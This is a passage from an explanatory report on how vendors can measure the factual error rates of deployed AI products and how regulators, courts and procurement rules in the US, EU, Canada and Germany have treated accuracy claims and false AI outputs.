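The European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers of AI systems it classifies as high-risk to report serious incidents to national authorities. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists what counts as serious: death, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Most factual errors would not qualify. An AI research assistant for lawyers is also probably not a high-risk system, since the relevant category covers software for judges.

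The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice that introduced draft guidance and a reporting template, said that the reporting duty would apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The reporting duty is in a different chapter of the Act, so the postponement may not formally cover it. But the postponed rules include those that define high-risk systems, so the duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

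Some companies will report to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that these include companies whose products run on general-purpose models they developed themselves.

### Measuring errors in live use

A vendor that wants an error rate has to look for errors itself. The most direct method is a random audit, in which experts check a random sample of the outputs customers received. Suppose the legal research vendor draws 2,000 of its 400,000 answers, and lawyers who check them against the cited sources find 3 errors. That is 150 per 100,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 50 to 440. Even the lower end is about 17 times the 3 per 100,000 the log suggested. The vendor can also estimate the reporting rate. The sample implies about 600 errors in all, so the 12 reports represent about one error in 50.

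The vendor should sample from all its answers, not just those that users rated or complained about. It still needs the incident log, because a sample is likely to miss rare but serious errors. If a note-writing product records a fatal dose once in 100,000 notes, a sample of 2,000 has only a 2 percent chance of including one.

Auditors miss errors too. To find out how many, the vendor can add deliberate errors, called seeded errors, to the material they check. If the lawyers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors along with the 3 real ones, the vendor can estimate that the sample contained 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 real errors, or 250 per 100,000 answers. This estimate is rough, because seeded errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The vendor should base seeded errors on errors from its log and add them only to copies, since a wrong dose in a live patient record could hurt someone.

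If two groups report errors independently, the overlap between their reports can help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose a hospital's nurses report 40 errors in AI-written summaries in a month, its pharmacists report 30, and 6 errors appear on both lists. The nurses found 6 of the pharmacists' 30 errors, or 20 percent. If they also found 20 percent of all errors, the total is 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200. In general, for two lists of *a* and *b* errors with *m* in common:

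estimated total = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

The two lists contain 64 different errors, so about 136 went unreported. This estimate is very uncertain because only 6 errors appear on both lists. A version of the formula adjusted for small samples gives a total of about 181, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 80 to 280.

The method assumes that an error on the first list is no more likely than other errors to be on the second. In practice, both groups will tend to notice the obvious errors, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The method also cannot count errors that neither group could have found. For example, comparing the Lexis and Westlaw lists might show how many court decisions both companies missed, but not how many false citations judges missed, because both lists include only errors that a judge noticed.

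Vendors also need to know when an update makes a product worse. Suppose auditors check 500 outputs a week and usually find about 5 errors. If the vendor sets an alert for 12 or more errors in a week, chance alone will trigger it about once every four years. But if an update doubles the error rate, the alert has only about a 30 percent chance of going off each week, so detecting the change will take a little over three weeks on average.

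The vendor can respond faster by recording the product version with every output and auditing a larger sample whenever the version changes. If another company supplies the model and may change it without notice, the vendor can ask the product the same questions every night and investigate when many answers change at once.

Alerts can stop working without anyone noticing. The UNC Law Library's article describes an automatic search its author had set up for Westlaw's warning notices about AI citations. The search stopped working when Westlaw changed the wording of the notice. A vendor whose error count falls to zero should check that its alert still detects a deliberately planted error before treating the drop as an improvement.

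### Privacy and cost

To audit live outputs, someone has to read patients' records or lawyers' confidential questions. Health privacy law and contracts limit what vendors can do with this material, and some customers do not let vendors keep it. Removing names and dates helps protect patients, but it prevents auditors from noticing when a summary has the wrong name or date.

A vendor could audit only customers who consent, but those customers may not be typical. If law firms with sensitive and complicated cases refuse, the audit will probably underestimate the error rate for their work. Alternatively, customers could audit their own outputs and send the vendor only the totals. The vendor could combine these totals only if all customers followed the same instructions for counting errors.

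Expert time is the main cost. At ten minutes per answer, checking 2,000 answers takes about 333 hours, or 26 hours a week for a quarter. Having a second lawyer check every answer would double that. A smaller vendor could check 300 answers in 50 hours, but its estimate would be much less precise.

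## Cases in which accuracy claims were challenged

A vendor that has not checked its outputs may have to defend its claims to a regulator. In the United States, Pieces Technologies, Workado and DoNotPay have all settled cases over claims they made to customers about what their AI products could do. None admitted wrongdoing, so the government's accounts remain allegations, and no judge has decided how much evidence the companies needed.

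Courts have done more to address the separate question of whether a company is responsible when its product gives a false answer. A Canadian tribunal and a German court have held companies responsible, while an American court has ruled for OpenAI.

### A rate of one in 100,000

In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces over the accuracy figures it had given hospitals, including its "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time so that its software could summarize each patient's condition and treatment. Paxton's investigation found that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety, according to his office's press release (2024).

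Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and accused Paxton of misrepresenting the agreement. The agreement, called an assurance of voluntary compliance, is milder than the press release and imposes no financial penalty. Since the case never went to trial, neither side had to prove its account of the hallucination rate.

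Under the agreement, Pieces must define any metric it advertises, explain how it calculated the metric, and make sure that hospital staff understand how far they should rely on its products. A definition would help because the advertised rate of severe hallucinations had no clear unit. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had recently announced more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries. If the rate was per summary, up to about 54 of them contained a severe hallucination. If it was per statement, and each summary held 40 statements, there could have been about 2,160 severe hallucinations.

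A company can define its metric, as required, and still choose one that isn't useful. Pieces could count a hallucination as severe only when it killed a patient, publish that definition, report a very low rate and still comply. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company was working on a way to classify hallucinations by risk, which would at least let a hospital see which ones the "severe" rate excludes.

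Pieces had produced enough summaries to test its claim. By the rule of three, it would have needed to check 300,000 of them, about 6 percent, and find no errors. Paxton did not announce how many Pieces had checked or what he thought the true rate was, so hospitals learned that the state distrusted the figure but not whether the true rate was 2 or 200 per 100,000.

### A test on the wrong kind of text

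From November 2022 to June 2024, Workado advertised that its detector could tell human writing from AI writing with 98 percent accuracy, or in some places 98.3 percent. It had a test result, but the test used a different kind of text than most of its customers submitted. According to the FTC's *Complaint in the Matter of Workado, LLC*, two students in Norway had made the model behind the detector for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online, and Workado had neither built nor trained it. Workado offered limited use for free and, for about a year, charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

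In *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, the students Sivesind and Winje reported 98.2 percent accuracy in distinguishing research abstracts written by people from those written by ChatGPT. The test used 3,000 abstracts, giving a 95 percent confidence interval of 97.7 to 98.6 percent, so the result was precise and unlikely to be due to chance.

But Workado sold the detector mainly to marketers, advertisers and students, and told them that it worked on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. The students had trained the model only on abstracts, and all the AI-written ones came from ChatGPT. Workado also advertised that the detector had learned from blog posts and Wikipedia, which the FTC alleged was untrue. The model did much worse on non-academic text:

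| Text tested | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | Share of all texts classified correctly | 98.2% |
| Non-academic text | Share of all texts classified correctly, best result | 74.5% |
| Non-academic text written by AI | Share identified as AI-written | 53.2% |

The students, Sivesind and Winje, had also published the weaker results, so Workado could have discovered the problem without running its own test. The type of text mattered a lot even for another detector, which they trained on a mixture of Wikipedia introductions and research abstracts. They report an F1 score of 99.7 percent on the introductions but only 82.9 percent on the abstracts.

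When the FTC announced the case, it confused two of the figures in the table. It gave the detector's accuracy on general text as 53 percent, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss." But 53.2 percent is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts that it caught. A coin toss would also flag half of all human-written texts, and the detector probably flagged far fewer. If the 53.2 percent sensitivity and the 74.5 percent overall accuracy came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector's specificity, the share of human-written texts it correctly identified, was 2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8 percent.

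The relevant figure depends on the customer. A marketer checking whether AI-written copy will pass as human needs high sensitivity, so the coin comparison is fair for that use. An editor also needs a low rate of false alarms. At these rates, if an editor checked 1,000 submitted articles, 100 of them written by AI, the detector would classify 91.5 percent of the articles correctly, but the editor would catch only 53 of the 100 AI-written ones and wrongly suspect about 38 human writers.

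The detector had another weakness that the FTC did not pursue. It highlighted each sentence in red, orange or green, while the students had tested whole abstracts. A single sentence gives a model much less text to analyze, so even a scholar checking an abstract had little reason to expect 98 percent accuracy for each highlighted sentence.

Workado settled, and the FTC issued its final order in August 2025. The company did not have to pay anything, but it had to email its subscribers about the settlement, and each violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088. The FTC's *Decision and Order in the Matter of Workado, LLC* lasts at least 20 years and requires the evidence behind any claim about how well Workado's detectors work to be sufficient "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence," so the company cannot rely on one favorable test and ignore the others. Workado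 must also keep any confusion matrices. These tables show how many human and AI texts a detector got right and wrong, so one would have made the low sensitivity easy to see.

The order does not give customers a right to see this evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a provision that would have required Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order mentions such a provision in a definition but does not include the provision itself.

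Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC declined, replying that the order already prohibited unsupported claims and that a company's evidence could include independent tests. This is reasonable for an agency that can demand Workado's records on ten days' notice, but customers can't demand those records and still have to trust the advertised figure.

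### A "robot lawyer" without a test

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service, which cost $36 every two months, as "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised "ironclad" demand letters. According to the FTC's *Complaint in the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the company never tested whether the service worked like a human lawyer. The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay's employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of the documents and advice from most of the legal features, and that the company had not employed or retained any lawyers to do so.

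The FTC's examples suggest that even a brief review by a lawyer would have found problems. A subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault could describe it only in a short phrase, which DoNotPay would turn into a half-page demand letter. The company claimed that another feature checked a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address, but the FTC alleged that it did not. DoNotPay also credited the Los Angeles Times with praise that a high school student had written for the newspaper's site for young contributors.

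DoNotPay made specific promises, such as letters tailored to the customer's case and citing the most relevant state law on defamation, which would have weakened any argument that "robot lawyer" was only a slogan. To support a comparison with lawyers, the company could have given the same disputes to lawyers and to its service, then asked other lawyers to grade the letters without knowing which were which. Vals AI later compared legal research products with lawyers in a similar way.

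DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order in the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, issued in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from claiming that a product works like a human lawyer, or making other claims about a product's performance, without competent and reliable evidence. The order covers other professional services as well, including medicine and accounting.

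The DoNotPay order requires the company to have evidence at the time it makes a claim. Seven months later, in the Workado order, the FTC added that the evidence must be timely and that the company must have it each time it repeats the claim. The newer wording suits AI products better because a vendor may replace the underlying model while its advertisement is still running.

### Responsibility for a false answer

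Pieces, Workado and DoNotPay were challenged over what they told customers about their products. A company can also be sued over an answer its product gives, even if it never advertised an accuracy rate. Such a case concerns one false answer and the harm it caused, so the product's error rate may hardly matter. A chatbot that gives one wrong answer in a million can still produce a defamatory one. The FTC, by contrast, can challenge an unsupported claim of 98 percent accuracy without finding a customer who received a wrong answer.

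*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims judgment from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot on the airline's website. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death in November 2022, and the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. According to the law firm Lerners, the chatbot gave a 90-day deadline but linked to a page saying that Air Canada did not offer the discount retroactively. Moffatt had not read the page.

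The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate," as Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

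Air Canada's chatbot gave a misgrounded answer, since the real page it linked to did not support what it said. The link did not protect Air Canada, so linking to a source may not protect vendors of research assistants when a summary is wrong. A law firm or hospital might have a weaker case than Moffatt did, because courts expect professionals to check their work.

Air Canada also raised a contractual defense, which failed because the airline never gave the tribunal the relevant terms. A company that produced its terms could do better. The legal scholar Steve Hedley called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis in an email discussion that includes Daly (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*.

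OpenAI won a similar dispute in Georgia. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) reports that, after several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 the court granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial.

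The court gave three independent reasons for ruling for OpenAI: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not recover damages. OpenAI's warnings supported the first reason. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes provides inaccurate information. Riehl also admitted that he had not believed the output, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes. His position was very different from that of a nurse who believes a false summary and gives the wrong drug.

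OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations helped it on the question of fault in a defamation lawsuit. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, interprets the opinion as implying that such efforts always rule out "actual malice," which in defamation law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The court also rejected the idea that a company is automatically liable for every hallucination its model produces. Goldman, a law professor, warns that judging a company by industry standards can make lawsuits expensive, because the parties must argue over what the industry and its standards are.

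A vendor's advertising could undermine its warnings. OpenAI's warnings gave Riehl a reason to doubt ChatGPT. But a vendor that promises "hallucination-free" citations encourages lawyers to trust them, so a court might give less weight to small print saying that answers may contain errors. Such small print also would not make up for an unsupported accuracy claim. "This tool can make mistakes" is true even of a detector that is 98 percent accurate, so Workado's customers could not have learned from it to expect 74.5 percent.

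On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich granted a publishing house an interim injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with search results. One overview had falsely described the publisher as running subscription scams under changing names, according to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*. The court treated the overviews as Google's own content rather than as search results (LG München I, 2026). Under the ruling, Google is therefore directly liable for false statements about companies in the overviews, and cannot use the protections that EU law gives search engines and companies that host other people's content.

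German courts have been more lenient about ordinary search results. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes the practical argument behind a 2018 ruling, that a search engine has no relationship with the people who write the pages it indexes and cannot investigate what they write. The Munich court reasoned that this argument does not excuse Google for an AI Overview, because Google can compare the overview with its sources without contacting anyone. The court found that Google had failed to do so even after the publisher complained by attorney's letter, email and Google's online form.

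This reasoning could matter to vendors of RAG systems, whose products also generate answers from retrieved documents and could check each statement against them. But the case involved a search engine that shows its summaries to the public, while a legal research assistant answers paying customers. The injunction also concerns particular statements about one publisher, so it does not establish how often AI Overviews are wrong.

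German law on this question is unsettled. Google said the Munich case involved "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that it planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). A Berlin court decided another case on AI search days after the Munich ruling, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The law firm SKW Schwarz says the two decisions share the principle that a provider is generally liable for an AI answer if it counts as the provider's own statement, though the courts took different approaches.

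### The FTC's 2026 investigation

On October 14, 2026, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The demands mainly concern safety incidents and safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) notes that they also cover marketing materials, according to Curi's unnamed source. This connects the demands only weakly to claims about factual accuracy, and a demand for documents is not an allegation that any claim is false.

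In 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a demand for all advertisements and public statements about the capabilities, accuracy or validity of its products, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*. It also asked for any research on how well consumers understood the products and a detailed description of how OpenAI marketed them to businesses. A vendor preparing for such a demand should keep its sales presentations along with its test results, because investigators will want to compare them.

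### What the settlements leave open

| Company and claim | Evidence held | Alleged defect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces: fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 | The company's own metrics | The metrics were probably inaccurate | Texas settlement, September 2024; no penalty; must define and explain its metrics |
| DoNotPay: "the world's first robot lawyer" | No test against a human lawyer | The claim had no adequate support | FTC settlement, January 2025; $193,000; needs evidence for future claims |
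| Workado: 98 percent accuracy | The students' test on research abstracts | The test did not cover the text customers submitted | FTC settlement, August 2025; no payment; needs evidence for future claims and must keep test records |

None of these settlements establishes how much evidence would have been enough. If Workado had tested its detector on 400 pieces of marketing copy and the detector had misclassified 7, its measured accuracy would have been 98.25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 96.4 to 99.1 percent. The FTC might have accepted this as support for "98 percent accuracy", or objected that the true figure could easily be 97 percent.

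The FTC might also have asked about each AI program that Workado named. If 200 of the 400 texts were AI-written, with 50 each from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, even a perfect result on Claude's 50 texts would not rule out an error rate of up to 6 percent for that program. The Workado order requires evidence sufficient by the standards of the relevant fields but sets no sample size. Crowell & Moring expects that adequate evidence will probably have to include information about how the company trained and tested the model. A vendor with the 400-text test would be in a much stronger position than Workado was, but could not cite an order or judgment showing that 400 texts were enough.

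## What governments require vendors to document

Government rules on AI, whether for purchasing or regulation, do little to settle how much evidence a vendor needs. The main American and European rules call for documents that bear on accuracy, but they set no maximum error rate. A buyer who relies on the documents alone may also miss many of a product's errors. When Ontario's auditor examined how the province had chosen its AI scribes, she found that all 20 approved vendors had submitted notes with errors.

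### The truth-seeking principle

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity," and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The other principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan.

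Every language model gives some false answers, so none could satisfy the truth-seeking principle if it required never being wrong. The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty is easier to test. An agency could ask the model questions on which good sources conflict and count how often it mentions the conflict.

The White House office that oversees federal agencies explained how to apply the order in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memorandum also known as M-26-04. It applies to any language model an agency buys, except for national security systems. When an agency asks vendors for bids, it must request:

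- the acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses of the model;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, risks and benchmark scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles.

Only the card is likely to contain evidence about accuracy, and the model's developer usually writes it. A vendor that adds its own retrieval, prompts and filters could therefore meet this minimum with accuracy scores for the model alone. Agencies must also ask about models built into other software they buy.

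An agency can ask for more documentation if its planned use calls for it, including what the developer did to improve factuality, the instructions the model follows when information is incomplete, and any changes a reseller made. It can also request benchmark scores that compare the model's accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. That comparison would be useful for a chatbot that answers the public's questions about benefits, because people often leave out details that determine the right answer.

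M-26-04 sets no accuracy threshold and names no test, so two vendors could both comply with scores from different benchmarks and different graders. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. OMB has a reason to limit what agencies demand, since vendors want to protect sensitive technical data such as model weights. But a vendor can disclose its sample size and its definition of an error without revealing its weights.

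The memo may matter more when a vendor's documents turn out to be false. OMB tells agencies to state in the contract that these requirements are material to eligibility and payment. This could help the government in a False Claims Act case, although the Supreme Court held in 2016 that such a label does not by itself settle whether a falsehood is material. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

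### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main purchasing agency, turned the truth-seeking principle into contract language in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). GSA released this draft in March 2026, a revised draft in June and the final clause in late September. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, compares the two drafts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), an article on the news site FedScoop, describes the final clause.

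| Version | What the contractor must do | How the government may test |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts to ensure" that the system is truthful | With its own benchmarks, which it need not disclose |
| June draft | Ensure that the system is truthful | With its own benchmarks, which it must disclose only if it uses the results against the contractor |
| Final clause | Use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy | With automated assessments of truthfulness and other factors |

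The final wording is more about the contractor's effort than its results. A vendor that worked reasonably hard to prevent errors could comply even if its product were wrong 10 percent of the time, while a vendor that did nothing might not comply even with an error rate of 1 percent. The March draft had no minimum accuracy score, and neither Will's account of the final clause nor the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) mentions one.

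The government's own tests could produce better evidence than a model card. The March draft allowed the government to test the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so the results would have described the product that federal employees use. Keeping the questions secret would also stop developers from training on them, but contractors could not then check the answers for mistakes like those in SimpleQA's answer key.

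Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes outputs less truthful. To comply, a vendor needs to know how accurate its product was before and after the change. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 2 to 3 percent. The vendor would need to check about 3,800 outputs from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A vendor that checks 100 outputs would probably miss the increase and might believe it had nothing to report.

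The clause became mandatory on October 19, 2026, although GSA still plans a formal rulemaking. It covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods on request, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), an article on reactions to the clause.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles", a requirement she called unworkable "both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology preferred the final clause to the drafts but told Will that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" broadly. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation had a similar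 worry about the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", because people disagree about what is ideological.

These objections are weaker for questions with a settled answer, such as the filing deadline for a tax form. A vendor could reduce disputes by agreeing with the agency in advance on a set of such questions and how to grade them. The vendor should not advertise a federal contract as proof of accuracy, since winning one does not require any particular score.

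### How Ontario tested its AI scribes

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, tested the products it approved. In April 2025, it set up a list of vendors from which doctors and other health professionals could buy AI scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how vendors got onto the list.

In the first stage, vendors declared that their products met requirements such as producing comprehensive notes. Those that did so moved on to a scored stage, where Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran their scribes on the recordings and sent back the notes, which medical professionals checked for accuracy and completeness.

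| Error in the test notes | Approved vendors |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Fabricated information or treatment suggestions | 9 of 20 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one note | 17 of 20 |
| Missed key details about mental health in both notes | 6 of 20 |

Some scribes added a therapy referral or blood test order that nobody in the recording had mentioned. One invented finding was "no masses found", which could lead another doctor to believe someone had examined the patient and ruled out a lump.

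Thirty percent of vendors missed details in both notes, and 85 percent missed details in at least one. A policy paper by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, and a chart in the audit both give the omission figure as 30 percent.

These percentages are shares of vendors, not error rates for notes. Each vendor submitted only two notes, which is far too few to rate any single product. Even a vendor with two perfect notes could claim, with 95 percent confidence, only that its error rate was below 78 percent. The results for the group are more informative, because errors cannot have been rare if all 20 vendors made them, unless both recordings were unusually difficult.

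The vendors also generated the notes without anyone from Supply Ontario watching. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the Auditor General pointed out that they could have processed each recording several times and sent the best result. If a scribe writes an error-free note 30 percent of the time, a vendor that ran it five times would have an 83 percent chance of getting at least one. The auditor did not report that any vendor had done this, but she recommended live demonstrations in future.

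Accuracy also counted for little in the final score:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 89 |
| System security | 93 | 55 |
| Willingness to accept the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
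| Total | 530 | 405 |

Vendors needed 371 points in total to pass, and no criterion had a minimum score. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy could pass with 73 percent of the remaining points, while one that scored zero for its presence in Ontario would have needed all of them. Without its accuracy points, the average approved vendor would still have passed with 393 points.

The auditor recommended giving accuracy, security, privacy and bias more weight and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario refused to change the weights, saying they were appropriate when combined with the first stage's mandatory requirements. This is a weak defense of the weight for accuracy, because vendors only had to declare that they met those requirements. The agency accepted the idea of minimum scores, but described them as a way to emphasize security and privacy controls, not accuracy.

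*If AI scribes were the test run* (Healthy Debate, 2026), written by doctors who use scribes, argues that the audit's most significant finding was Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' self-reporting, rather than the hallucinations. The audit gives other examples of this reliance. All 20 vendors declared that they kept the necessary security documents, but 11 submitted no outside audit report or certification. For a separate facial recognition system that checks people's identities, a ministry accepted a vendor's test on 214 people, although the vendor's own report had called that group "too small".

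A better test of the scribes would not have taken much work. With 30 recordings instead of two, the 20 vendors would have produced 600 notes, which reviewers could have checked in 100 hours at ten minutes per note. A vendor with no errors in its 30 notes could have claimed an error rate below about 10 percent on consultations of that kind.

The auditor contrasted Ontario with England, where the National Health Service told its organizations in April 2025 to use only scribes that vendors had registered as Class I medical devices. But British manufacturers generally assess Class I devices themselves, so registration is not an independent check of accuracy either. An Ontario vendor should be careful about advertising its place on the approved list, because many doctors would assume the province had found the scribe's notes accurate.

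### Errors found after delivery

Governments also buy work that contractors prepare with AI, and may not learn how the contractor used it. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report on its system for penalizing welfare recipients, which Deloitte had prepared under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited nonexistent research and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of GPT-4o, and in October it agreed to repay the final installment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

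A model card would not have revealed these errors, because they were in one particular report. Someone had to look up the sources. The department could have done this before publishing, or required Deloitte to certify that a person had checked every citation.

The new American rules would probably not have covered such a report. M-26-04 excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally and by its own choice, and GSA's clause generally excludes tools used internally and not delivered to the government. GSA narrowed the clause after contractors complained about its reach, and there is a good argument for not regulating every tool a consultant uses. An agency that buys reports should therefore set its own fact-checking terms, whatever software the contractor uses.

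### Accuracy figures under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring vendors to report an error rate. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use.

Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the accuracy that the provider tested for and that customers can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For a product that summarizes case files, these might include handwritten documents or files in a second language. Providers must also keep signed and dated test reports in their technical documentation, which regulators can inspect. Customers have no general right to see those reports, so they would have to ask for them in the contract.

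The Act does not define "appropriate" with a number, and a single number would make little sense for products as different as exam graders and medical devices. It also leaves providers considerable freedom to choose their metrics. For example, research tools for courts can count as high-risk, and a provider of one might try to declare only how often the tool invents cases and leave out how often its answers are misgrounded. A regulator could object because the Act requires relevant metrics, but someone still has to decide which metrics are relevant.

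Technical standards should help providers choose an accuracy metric. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has requested and accepted, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they fell behind. In October 2025, they adopted emergency measures intended to make the main standards available by the end of 2026. A provider without a standard to follow must choose its own metric and be ready to defend it.

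Late standards were one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules. These rules include Articles 13 and 15, which will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many products sold with reliability claims will still fall outside both articles. These probably include AI research assistants for lawyers and scribes that only take notes, unless a scribe counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Their vendors can still follow Article 13 voluntarily, and a hospital or law firm can already require them to do so by contract.

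### The FTC's draft on "suppression of accuracy"

American regulators have focused instead on companies that deliberately make their products less accurate. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission published a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which would apply the existing ban on deceptive practices to companies that market AI systems.

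Frankfurt Kurnit reads the draft to mean that even general marketing implies a promise of reliability. A company that secretly steers its model toward other goals breaks that promise. For example, a legal publisher might instruct its AI research assistant to prefer the publisher's own guides to more recent court decisions. This would mislead a lawyer who assumed that the assistant was looking for the best authority.

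The draft treats hallucinations separately from steering because a developer does not choose to produce them. The distinction depends on the company's conduct, which the answers may not reveal. If the assistant describes an overruled case as good law, the cause could be a hallucination or the publisher's instruction. An error rate counts both the same way. A vendor would need records of its system prompts, filters and training instructions to show that it does not steer its product. M-26-04 already allows agencies to request much of this material. A vendor with no hidden steering would still need evidence for any accuracy figure it advertised, as Workado did.

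Under the draft's theory, a company may steer its model if it tells users. The publisher could state beside each answer that the assistant gives priority to the publisher's guides. A sentence deep in the terms of service would probably not be enough.

The argument for the draft is that users can't see a system prompt and are unlikely to detect steering themselves. A hospital that found its summaries less reliable than expected could test them, but the results would not show whether the vendor had made them worse on purpose.

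The main objection is that "accurate" has no agreed meaning for many questions. A patient's recorded warfarin dose is a matter of fact, but whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for that patient depends partly on what the patient cares about, and experts may also disagree about the evidence. If a developer trains its model to present both sides, one reader may see an honest account of the disagreement and another may see suppression of the right answer. The FTC would have to decide which reader is right before it could call the training deceptive.

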